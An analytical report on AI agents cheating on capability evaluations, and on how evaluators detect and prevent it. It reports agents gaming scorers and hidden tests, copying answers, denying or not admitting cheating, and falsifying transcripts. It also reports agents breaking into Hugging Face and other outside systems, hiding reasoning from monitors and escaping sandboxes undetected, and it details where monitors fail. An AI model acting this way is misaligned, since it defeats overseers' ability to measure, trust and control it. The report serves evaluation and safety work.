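Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. This is the curve from item response theory, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve each time.

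The formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as the formula assumes. Researchers can check this assumption only where METR has tasks, and none of those takes longer than 30 hours, so a horizon far beyond that depends entirely on the formula. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

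Cheating affects the curve by changing the success rate on each task. Suppose that in six runs at a 20-hour task, a model succeeds properly once, fails once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR drops the cheated runs. If the model cheats in all six runs, the rate is 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second, while the third removes the task from the data.

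### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version labelled "railfree", access to the model's unedited chain of thought, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with its standard scaffold. In some runs, the model put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

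| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Taken alone, the first figure might suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was no advance on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier that METR had put at about 12 hours. Someone who saw only the last figure might think GPT-5.6 Sol could do what Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks of software development. The interval for dropped runs extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

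Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheated runs as successes instead of failures raised its time horizon by a factor of at least 24. Other sources of error are much smaller. METR estimates that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent estimates by up to 35%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

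GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had shown a smaller version of the same problem. Its horizon was 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours, about 2.3 times as long, when cheating counted as success, according to Smith's AI-generated news article *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. The gap may have been larger for GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated more on these tasks, but its horizon was also closer to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, where a few extra passes can change the estimate a lot.

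### Why dropping the runs made the estimate worse

When METR dropped the cheated runs, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so only the longest ones show where that happens. Without them, METR has to extrapolate the curve from results on shorter tasks.

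Small differences in those results then change the horizon greatly. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, and the only other results are for eight-hour tasks. If we draw METR's curve through the two points, the horizon depends on the eight-hour success rate as follows.

| Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 70% | 30 hours |
| 75% | 64 hours |
| 80% | 280 hours |

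A difference of five percentage points is one run in 20, which could easily be chance. A few results from 20-hour tasks would narrow the range considerably, because they would show directly whether the success rate had dropped below half at that length.

METR's data on Claude Opus 4.6 show that a few tasks can greatly change a model's time horizon. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose details are public, the model's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Five long machine learning tasks accounted for almost all of the change. METR believes the model's high scores on them were legitimate, so the drop came from removing good data.

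The standard rule avoids losing tasks, but it can make the estimate too low or too high. It counts every run in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated as a failure, so 11.3 hours would be too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, which would make the figure too high. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats. A clearer prompt could therefore raise the horizon under the standard rule without changing the model's ability, if the model then honestly solved some tasks it had cheated on before.

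METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. The estimate of more than 270 hours was far outside the range METR's tasks could support. The 71-hour estimate had an interval so wide that it excluded almost nothing above 13 hours. The 11.3-hour estimate looks more precise, but its interval is valid only if it is right to count cheated runs as failures, which METR could not establish.

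### The other evidence METR used

METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

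The trend is evidence against the largest estimate, 270 hours. The length of task that leading models can complete had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so at that rate we would expect around 24 hours four months later. Reaching 270 hours would take about four and a half doublings, or 18 months.

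This is sensible evidence about what is likely, but weak evidence about this particular model. Testing a model before release is partly meant to find out whether it has departed from the trend, which can't be learned from the trend itself. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and METR does not report whether the company had checked them for cheating. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it relies less on METR's own measurement than a reader would expect from an outside evaluation.

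The failed measurement also affected the most important part of the assessment. METR had concentrated on capability because it thought current models' limited capability, more than their alignment, was the main safeguard against a catastrophic loss of control. On alignment, it noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured by how openly the model did so. OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents and OpenAI had shared them, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. The events of July weakened that argument, because the leaders handling OpenAI's response did not know about the notes on its package server.

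METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published summary. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### METR's measurements since June

METR's tasks were already becoming too easy. METR expanded the suite in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but a month later it described the new version as "nearly saturated" (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). In March, it corrected a mistake in the fitting method, and the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. These changes are small compared with the effect of the scoring rule on GPT-5.6 Sol.

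In September, METR's public list of time horizons still had no entry for that model. METR publishes a figure once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in, but it also leaves out some models because its staff time is limited.

METR released a new set of measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their title, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measuring these capabilities is becoming harder. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful.

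Longer tasks fix part of the problem by providing results in the range where the old suite had none, but they don't settle how to score a cheated run. If a model cheats in every run at a 100-hour task, the evaluator again has to choose whether to record 0%, 100% or no data. Human scoring removes some of the shortcuts that work on an automatic scorer, but it is slower and depends more on judgement.

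If models stopped cheating, the three rules would all give the same score. OpenAI has reported progress towards this. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while its successor never did. A model that never does so on this test could still cheat on METR's tasks, where much of the cheating involved hidden tests and answers rather than outside targets.

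### Copied answers and an empty submission

The same distortion occurs in tests of scientific work. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 transcripts from a range of agent benchmarks. They argue that a score supports a claim about an ability only if an agent needs that ability to succeed. They measure the damage from a shortcut as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

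where S_exploit is the score obtained with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. To find S_intended, an evaluator can run the task again with the shortcut closed or use a comparable set of honest runs.

The worst affected benchmark was Frontier Science, where agents are supposed to solve the problems themselves, but many found the research paper behind a problem and copied its solution. GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 passed 494 of their 960 combined runs. Shao and colleagues found that 331 of those passes overstated the model's ability, nearly all because the agent had copied from the source.

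The pass rate is 51% if those 331 runs count as successes, 26% if we exclude them, and 17% if they count as failures. Even 17% may be too high, because the automated method Shao and colleagues used can miss copying. On 53 transcripts labelled by people, it missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged only 2 honest runs.

Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.40 for the rest, so the difference, G, is about 0.45. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of copying, because agents that find the source may differ in other ways, such as how long they keep searching. But the copying itself is well documented and occurred at similar rates in both models.

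Only one other benchmark had a rate comparable to Frontier Science's, and several had no confirmed cases. Some samples contained only transcripts that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't show how common the problem is in the whole benchmark.

A score can also be too high when the agent hasn't cheated. On WildClawBench, a set of long, realistic tasks for agents, Shao and colleagues found that a scoring fault gave full marks to an empty submission. The correct score was zero, so G was 1.00, the largest possible value. An evaluator who searched the transcript for cheating would not have found any.

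### A benchmark that halved its scores

Faults in a test can hide ability as easily as exaggerate it. Kirgis and colleagues found a clear case in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent serves a simulated customer as a customer service representative and has to follow the airline's written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then had language models review the transcripts and checked each task by hand.

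Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. The benchmark's usual measure gives credit for a task only if the agent would succeed in five attempts out of five. On that measure, 13 agents averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones.

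The two averages also imply that the agents averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, since each half has 25 tasks and the overall average is the mean of the two halves. The agents almost never passed the faulty tasks reliably, and their scores on that half of the benchmark mostly reflected the faults in the tasks.

Removing faulty tasks affects scores differently from dropping cheated runs. Kirgis and colleagues removed the same 25 tasks for all agents, because those tasks had faults that didn't depend on what the agent did. An evaluator who drops cheated runs removes different tasks for each model, depending on where that model cheated. The remaining tasks may then be easier for one model than for another, so the models' scores are no longer comparable.

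Deciding which tasks are faulty also involves judgement. Researchers at Amazon separately reviewed the same benchmark and flagged 24 of its 50 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two groups disagreed about nine tasks, so the 40.0% figure could move somewhat with a different list, but both groups found roughly half the benchmark unsound.

A scoring bug in METR's HCAST task collection, which supplies 157 of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, according to Kirgis and colleagues. On CORE-Bench, overly strict scoring of numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

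None of these agents lost marks because of probing. Direct evidence that probing lowers scores is scarce, and the clearest cases are the four BrowseComp questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. One reason for the scarcity may be that evaluators look mainly at successful runs. Kirgis and colleagues advise comparing how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs, and say that reward hacking is not a major concern for overestimation if nearly all of it occurs in failed runs. That is correct, but probing in failed runs could have made the score too low. An evaluator who reads only the successful runs will find inflated results but miss the runs in which probing left the agent no budget for the task.

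An agent can spend most of its budget on something other than the work under test. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but of the roughly $1,000 it spent, $25 went on developing the app and the other 97.5% on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The checking was a wasteful part of the task, not probing, but a spending cap of a few hundred dollars could have made the run fail for reasons unrelated to programming skill.

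### Ability shown outside the task

A failed run can contain stronger evidence of ability than a successful one. Breaking into Hugging Face did not raise the ExploitGym agents' scores, but it showed that they could attack a real company's systems. Many of the agents involved were stuck on tasks that no model had solved, so an evaluator who recorded only solved tasks would have missed this ability.

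This matters most when a score is meant to warn of danger. A benchmark normally reports an average over many runs, but Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that early warning requires knowing the most an agent can do under favourable conditions. A single break-in shows that a model can carry one out, but not how often it would succeed, and the agents in this case had unusually large budgets and help from one another. An evaluator therefore needs to report the break-in separately, because adding a point to the benchmark score would describe neither the ability nor its reliability.

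### Is finding a shortcut an ability?

Some people argue that an agent that reaches the goal by an unforeseen route should still get credit, because it has shown resourcefulness and evaluators have no reason to prefer their own route. This argument has some merit. Finding a hidden answer can take persistence and technical skill, and in ordinary work we would praise a programmer who found an existing fix instead of writing a new one.

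Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses a test with the real use of a model. A benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the environment changed slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol could extract an expected answer from METR's task because somebody had already written one down. A company that gives an agent seven weeks of new software work has no such answer for it to find, so the 270-hour figure would be very weak evidence that the agent could do the job.

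An experiment by Shao and colleagues separates the two kinds of ability. The task was to work out from data which variables cause which others. The program that produced the data always listed causes before their effects, and using this order raised a method's score from 0.018 to 0.639. Noticing the order was clever and using it broke no obvious rule, but real-world data does not list causes first, so the method would be useless for the research the test is meant to represent. Shuffling the variables removes the advantage but should not affect a method that can really infer causes.

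The objection is strongest in security testing, where finding unexpected ways into a system is close to the ability the test is named for. An agent that escapes a sandbox has demonstrated a security skill, and recording the run only as a failure would hide it. But an agent that produces an ExploitGym flag without attacking the target has not shown that it can exploit the specified vulnerability, even if it is skilled at breaking into other systems. A defender can't learn from that flag whether the vulnerability is exploitable.

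## How can evaluators detect it?

Evaluators have to find cheated runs before they can apply any rule for scoring them. They can read transcripts themselves, have a language model read them, ask the agent what it did, study its written reasoning, or rely on security alerts from the computers that run the test. Each method misses cases that another would catch. In both large incidents of July 2026, a security alert prompted the evaluator's investigation after agents had been acting out of scope for days.

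### Reading transcripts by hand

Reading transcripts is the slowest method, but a person can notice behaviour that nobody thought to search for. AISI began its study of 6,390 transcripts by reading failed attempts at ten tasks, looking for software faults and for signs that a model wasn't showing its full ability. The readers noticed that model B4 kept refusing to work, that A4 wavered between approaches, and that A1 wrote that it had tried everything.

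Many of these transcripts had more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 40 minutes to read one that long and more than two working years to read 6,390. Evaluators therefore read a sample, which is enough to find common behaviour but not rare behaviour. If 12% of runs contain cheating, 20 random transcripts will include at least one case about 92% of the time. If only one run in 23,500 contains a break-in, as in Anthropic's review of its past tests, 100 random transcripts will include one about 0.4% of the time.

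The choice of transcripts also matters. AISI started with failed attempts, which can't reveal an agent that passed with a copied answer.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody can classify reward hacking without the full set of instructions and constraints, so a record of the agent's steps is not enough. These instructions and constraints may be spread across the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider's system message, which can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

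### What activity profiles reveal

AISI then used a computer to count the messages and tool calls in each transcript and measure the length of the models' comments. Attempts with fewer than 100 messages had mostly succeeded. B4's refusals showed up as a large group of transcripts with around 800 messages each. AISI found that 95% of the model's messages in this group were refusals. A transcript with fewer than two messages from the model would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken scorer, but there were none.

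The typical comment from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. Long comments became more common as an attempt went on, and the models tended to stop using tools when they wrote them. They had stopped working on the task and were summarising their progress or asking for help. The pass rate doesn't distinguish these attempts from ones where the agent kept working until its budget ran out.

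Probing would be harder to spot in such a profile because an agent uses tools constantly whether it is probing its sandbox or working hard on the task. AISI counted which tools the agents used, but not which machines or files they used them on. Counting by target would be more informative, but someone would first have to list the systems that belong to each task.

### Building a monitor and checking it

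An LLM monitor can read every transcript, but it only looks for what its instructions describe, so the evaluator first has to define the behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues advise deciding at the start what the results are for, because this determines which errors matter most. If an evaluator is looking for agents that delete a database, the monitor should miss as few cases as possible, even if it raises some false alarms, because deletions are rare and easy for a person to confirm. An evaluator who wants to publish a cheating rate has to limit both missed cases and false alarms.

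Evaluators also have to decide what the monitor reads. In its early study, AISI had GPT-4.1 check one message at a time for a particular statement, such as a refusal, which gave more reliable results than checking whole transcripts. But the scans covered only the tested models' comments, so they would have missed a command aimed at the wrong machine. The monitor in AISI's July 2026 cheating study read both the models' reasoning and their actions.

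Reading every transcript can be expensive. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 transcripts for one statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100. METR's investigation of the ExploitGym agents used about $400,000 worth of free model access and covered about 1,300 much longer transcripts and the message board.

Evaluators then need examples that people have labelled. The evaluators run the monitor, read what it flags, rewrite its instructions to reduce false alarms, and repeat. To estimate how many cases it misses, they test it on known examples of the behaviour, preferably ones they did not use while revising it. In its early study, AISI only spot-checked the scanner's answers and said statistical validation would have been better, but it did estimate the share of missed cases for the July monitor.

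These error rates determine what a flagged share means. Let c be the share of runs that really contain cheating, s the share of those runs that the monitor flags, and f the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. The total share flagged is

q = sc + f(1 − c)

so the true rate is

c = (q − f) / (s − f)

AISI's published account gives neither s, the share of cheating runs its monitor catches, nor f, the share of honest runs it wrongly flags, though both can greatly affect the estimated cheating rate. Shao and colleagues' automated check for copied answers caught 29 of 38 known cases (s = 76%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 15 honest runs (f = 13%). If AISI's monitor had those error rates, the 14.1% of GPT-5.4 runs it flagged would imply a true cheating rate of only about 1%. With the same s and no false alarms, the rate would be about 18%.

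AISI uses a different monitor, which it revised to reduce false alarms, so 1% is probably far too low. But a monitor that seems fairly accurate on a small test set can still produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Small test sets also leave the miss rate uncertain. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 known examples, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in have a similar gap. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product, a second model that checks risky actions, on recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI does not report how often the reviewer would have flagged honest work on the same tasks. It also says that its product safeguards against misuse would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym responses as unsafe. These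 safeguards would help block an attacker, but evaluators can't use them to find agents that have left the assigned task, because they flag the task itself.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the agent afterwards whether it did anything suspicious or forbidden. In the July 2026 study, AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) makes the stronger claim that most of the models would not admit to cheating.

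AISI published answers in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each called their behaviour acceptable in one case and unacceptable in another. One answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model will judge its next run.

A model that accurately describes what it did, but describes it as allowed, still helps the evaluator find the relevant part of the transcript. Denying the action is a more serious failure because it may lead the evaluator to skip the transcript altogether. An admission is therefore a good reason to read a run closely, but evaluators can't treat a denial as a reason to clear it.

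Asking a model about its limits beforehand may not predict its behaviour either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's cyber-range incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

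### Reading the chain of thought

An agent's written reasoning can show what it is trying to do before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended investing in monitoring this reasoning alongside other safeguards, but warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and might stop working as models change.

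AISI's July results support the first warning. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. In other cases, a model's reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model sometimes took the action anyway and sometimes did not.

This part of the study covers only three of the five models because AISI could not see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning at the step the monitor flagged, because it adjusts how much it reasons before each action. The missing reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it was hiding anything. AISI had the same problem in its earlier study, where two models reasoned very little even though AISI had set their reasoning to "high".

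OpenAI's technical report, by contrast, describes the ExploitGym agents as "highly explicit in their CoT" about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Both findings may be correct, because OpenAI and AISI looked at different behaviour. Deceiving a scorer takes planning over many steps, and the agents did much of that planning in writing. AISI counted every detected attempt to cheat, including simple ones. An agent can search the web for a solution without first writing down why.

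The models and settings also differed. Some of the ExploitGym agents had unusually large reasoning budgets, which gave them more room to explain their actions than an Opus 4.7 agent that skips reasoning at many steps.

How OpenAI found its cases may matter most, because its review of past runs relied heavily on reading chains of thought, which is more likely to find agents that wrote about what they were doing. AISI's monitor also read the actions, so it could flag an agent that had written nothing relevant. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts its agents made without mentioning them. Its statement is good evidence that some very serious cheating was easy to read in the chains of thought, but it doesn't show that agents rarely cheated without writing about it.

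A model's stated reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were simulated. A monitor that accepted this reasoning might dismiss the attack as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

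All of these methods depend on accurate records. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, but METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Alerts from the computer system

Security alerts come from the computers and networks, so they don't depend on what the agent writes. On AISI's cyber ranges, an alert about data leaving through Tor led staff to look at the agent's activity within minutes. They soon found the malicious code it had submitted to a public project, but they needed the transcript to understand what had happened.

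The out-of-scope actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it was relying on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The alert also depended on the agent's choice to use Tor to get around some of the code-hosting site's network restrictions. An agent that used its permitted internet connection to look up a solution would probably not have set off any alarm. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since introduced real-time monitoring of its evaluations.

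OpenAI had several warnings before it discovered the Hugging Face break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The technical report describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but advised that the run did not need to stop |
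| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Staff took the server offline, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to the package server | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

In June, staff detected the scanning and correctly traced it to the evaluation. They also saw that agents were using the package server to post messages to each other. Staff may have found this activity easy to dismiss because agents in a security test are supposed to attack computers. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later.

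The alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI linked the agents to the attack after it found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Without Hugging Face's detection and public announcement, OpenAI might have taken longer to understand what its agents had done.

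An evaluator looking only at the benchmark scores would have missed both incidents. But security alerts also miss a lot, because reading a file inside the sandbox or searching the web for an answer can ruin a capability measurement without looking like a security problem.

### Monitoring is getting harder

Several of these methods work less well on the newest models, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected in May. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

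Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends partly on the model needing to write it out to solve hard problems. AISI tested this need by having models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this may also be able to plan a fairly complicated shortcut without leaving anything for a monitor to read. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it on their own.

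In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the runs where it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The experiment tested what a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards could do when asked, not how often it would try on its own. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

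Developers report the same trend. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google DeepMind says the same of Gemini 4 Argon compared with its earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Such behaviour would include much of what the ExploitGym agents did, but not a quick search for an answer.

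Many models now also suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so telling an agent about a monitor can leave the monitor with less evidence.

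The 96% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 43% for the same model, because a model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behavior. AISI counted every run in which the model considered that possibility, whereas Anthropic's figure, which cheema explains is based on the model's internal activity, covers only cases where the awareness affected a choice.

Evaluators can test the effect of suspicion by changing the cues that make a task look artificial, keeping the task itself the same, and seeing whether the amount of probing changes. This is a better test than comparing runs with and without suspicion. When suspicion appears in 96% of runs, only 4 in 100 are left for comparison, and those may be unusual in other ways.

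## How can evaluators prevent it or limit its effect?

Evaluators also try to remove the reasons and opportunities for probing before a run begins, because detecting a cheated run afterwards doesn't show how well the agent would have done without cheating. Several organisations published rules for this after the incidents of July 2026, but few of these rules have been tested in a controlled way. Clear instructions are best supported by evidence, though they don't work on every model.

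### Checking that the task can be solved

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists practices for every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, including confirming before the run that each challenge is solvable in principle. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The main evidence for such checks comes from the ExploitGym message board, where agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved.

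To check that a task they built can be solved, evaluators can simply follow the intended solution in the environment the agent will use and see whether it produces the flag. Tasks based on real vulnerabilities are harder to check because, as METR notes, it is not always trivial to determine whether a vulnerability allows an attack.

OpenAI could have run only the 700 ExploitGym tasks that some model had solved. That would have removed nearly everything the agents discussed on the board, but also the 198 unsolved tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability. A model that solved even 20 of those would be important news. One compromise is to run and report the unsolved tasks separately, and monitor them more closely.

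A solvable task can also break during the run. In two of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent lost contact with its target after starting work, so evaluators need to keep checking that the target is running.

Dry runs catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs before their App Store test and fixed several problems they found. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes cases in which a misconfigured test environment let models attack a real website. These cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even if the rate were one in 10,000, a team doing 100 dry runs would have a 1% chance of seeing the problem, while a full evaluation of 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing it.

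### Saying what is forbidden

Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and to phrase them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still holds, but the claim becomes false, and an agent that finds a working connection may decide that the internet is part of the simulation.

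Giving agents a list of targets is not enough to keep them within scope. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt in AISI's cyber-range test named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. It didn't explain how agents could use the open internet, where the unsanctioned actions took place. Irregular had given agents its target's internal addresses, yet a few still targeted a real domain that happened to share the fictional company's name. Irregular now plans to recheck such names before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

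Instructions can have a large effect, as they did in ImpossibleBench and in Anthropic's replays with Claude Opus 4.7. But the ExploitGym agents knowingly broke explicit rules, and reminders to Mythos 5 soon became much less effective, so evaluators may need to repeat the limits throughout a long run.

### What the hundredfold reduction leaves to measure

OpenAI has reported an even larger effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that replacing the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with the scaffold and system prompt from its products could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

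The result is preliminary. The technical report identifies the scaffold as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another, and it gives no underlying rates. The scaffold and the prompt changed together, so readers can't tell which mattered. The prompt is more likely to be the cause, because OpenAI's Codex prompts encourage models to stay within bounds. Other models may respond less to such prompts, as o3 did to the strict instructions in ImpossibleBench.

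A hundredfold reduction can also leave a lot of misconduct in a large test. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a test of this kind. If that is the baseline, the reduced rate is about 0.5%, so roughly 100 of 20,000 agents would still attack something they shouldn't, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

A run with the product prompt is good evidence of how the product behaves for an ordinary customer, but it may not measure the most a model can do, which is what ExploitGym is meant to estimate. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks the models solved under each prompt, which matters as much as the reduction. If a model solves just as many tasks with the product prompt, evaluators should always use it. If it solves fewer, either some of the earlier passes came from forbidden routes or the prompt made the model give up on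 tasks it could have solved. Evaluators would have to read the transcripts of the tasks it no longer solved to find out which.

The product prompt also doesn't show what a malicious user could achieve by getting around those instructions. An evaluator interested in misuse could instead write a prompt that forbids out-of-scope actions and urges the model to persist within the scope. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

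### Isolating the environment

Anthropic asks its partners to run cyber tests without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, first by studying the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to get out under close human supervision. This probing is a separate task, so it doesn't use up the capability test's budget.

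AISI and OpenAI announced changes of their own after July.

| Area | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Staff must justify it for each evaluation | None for high-risk work, direct or indirect, apart from a cached service for specific needs |
| Isolation | Finer network controls on cyber ranges, as in its other evaluations | Virtual-machine sandboxes, two independent layers of network control, and no shared package server |
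| Monitoring | Real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions | Monitoring of reasoning and actions, with the goal of covering all work in which a model has tools |
| Task design | Checks that tasks are solvable as intended | No solvability check in its plan of action |

The last row is surprising because OpenAI itself names impossible tasks as a significant reason its agents began to probe. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it made its changes. By 1 October, it had completed the first phase and could resume most of its testing.

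Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is almost certainly right, since all four needed an internet connection. But OpenAI's agents had no direct connection and got out through a service they shared, so isolation has to cover everything an agent can reach.

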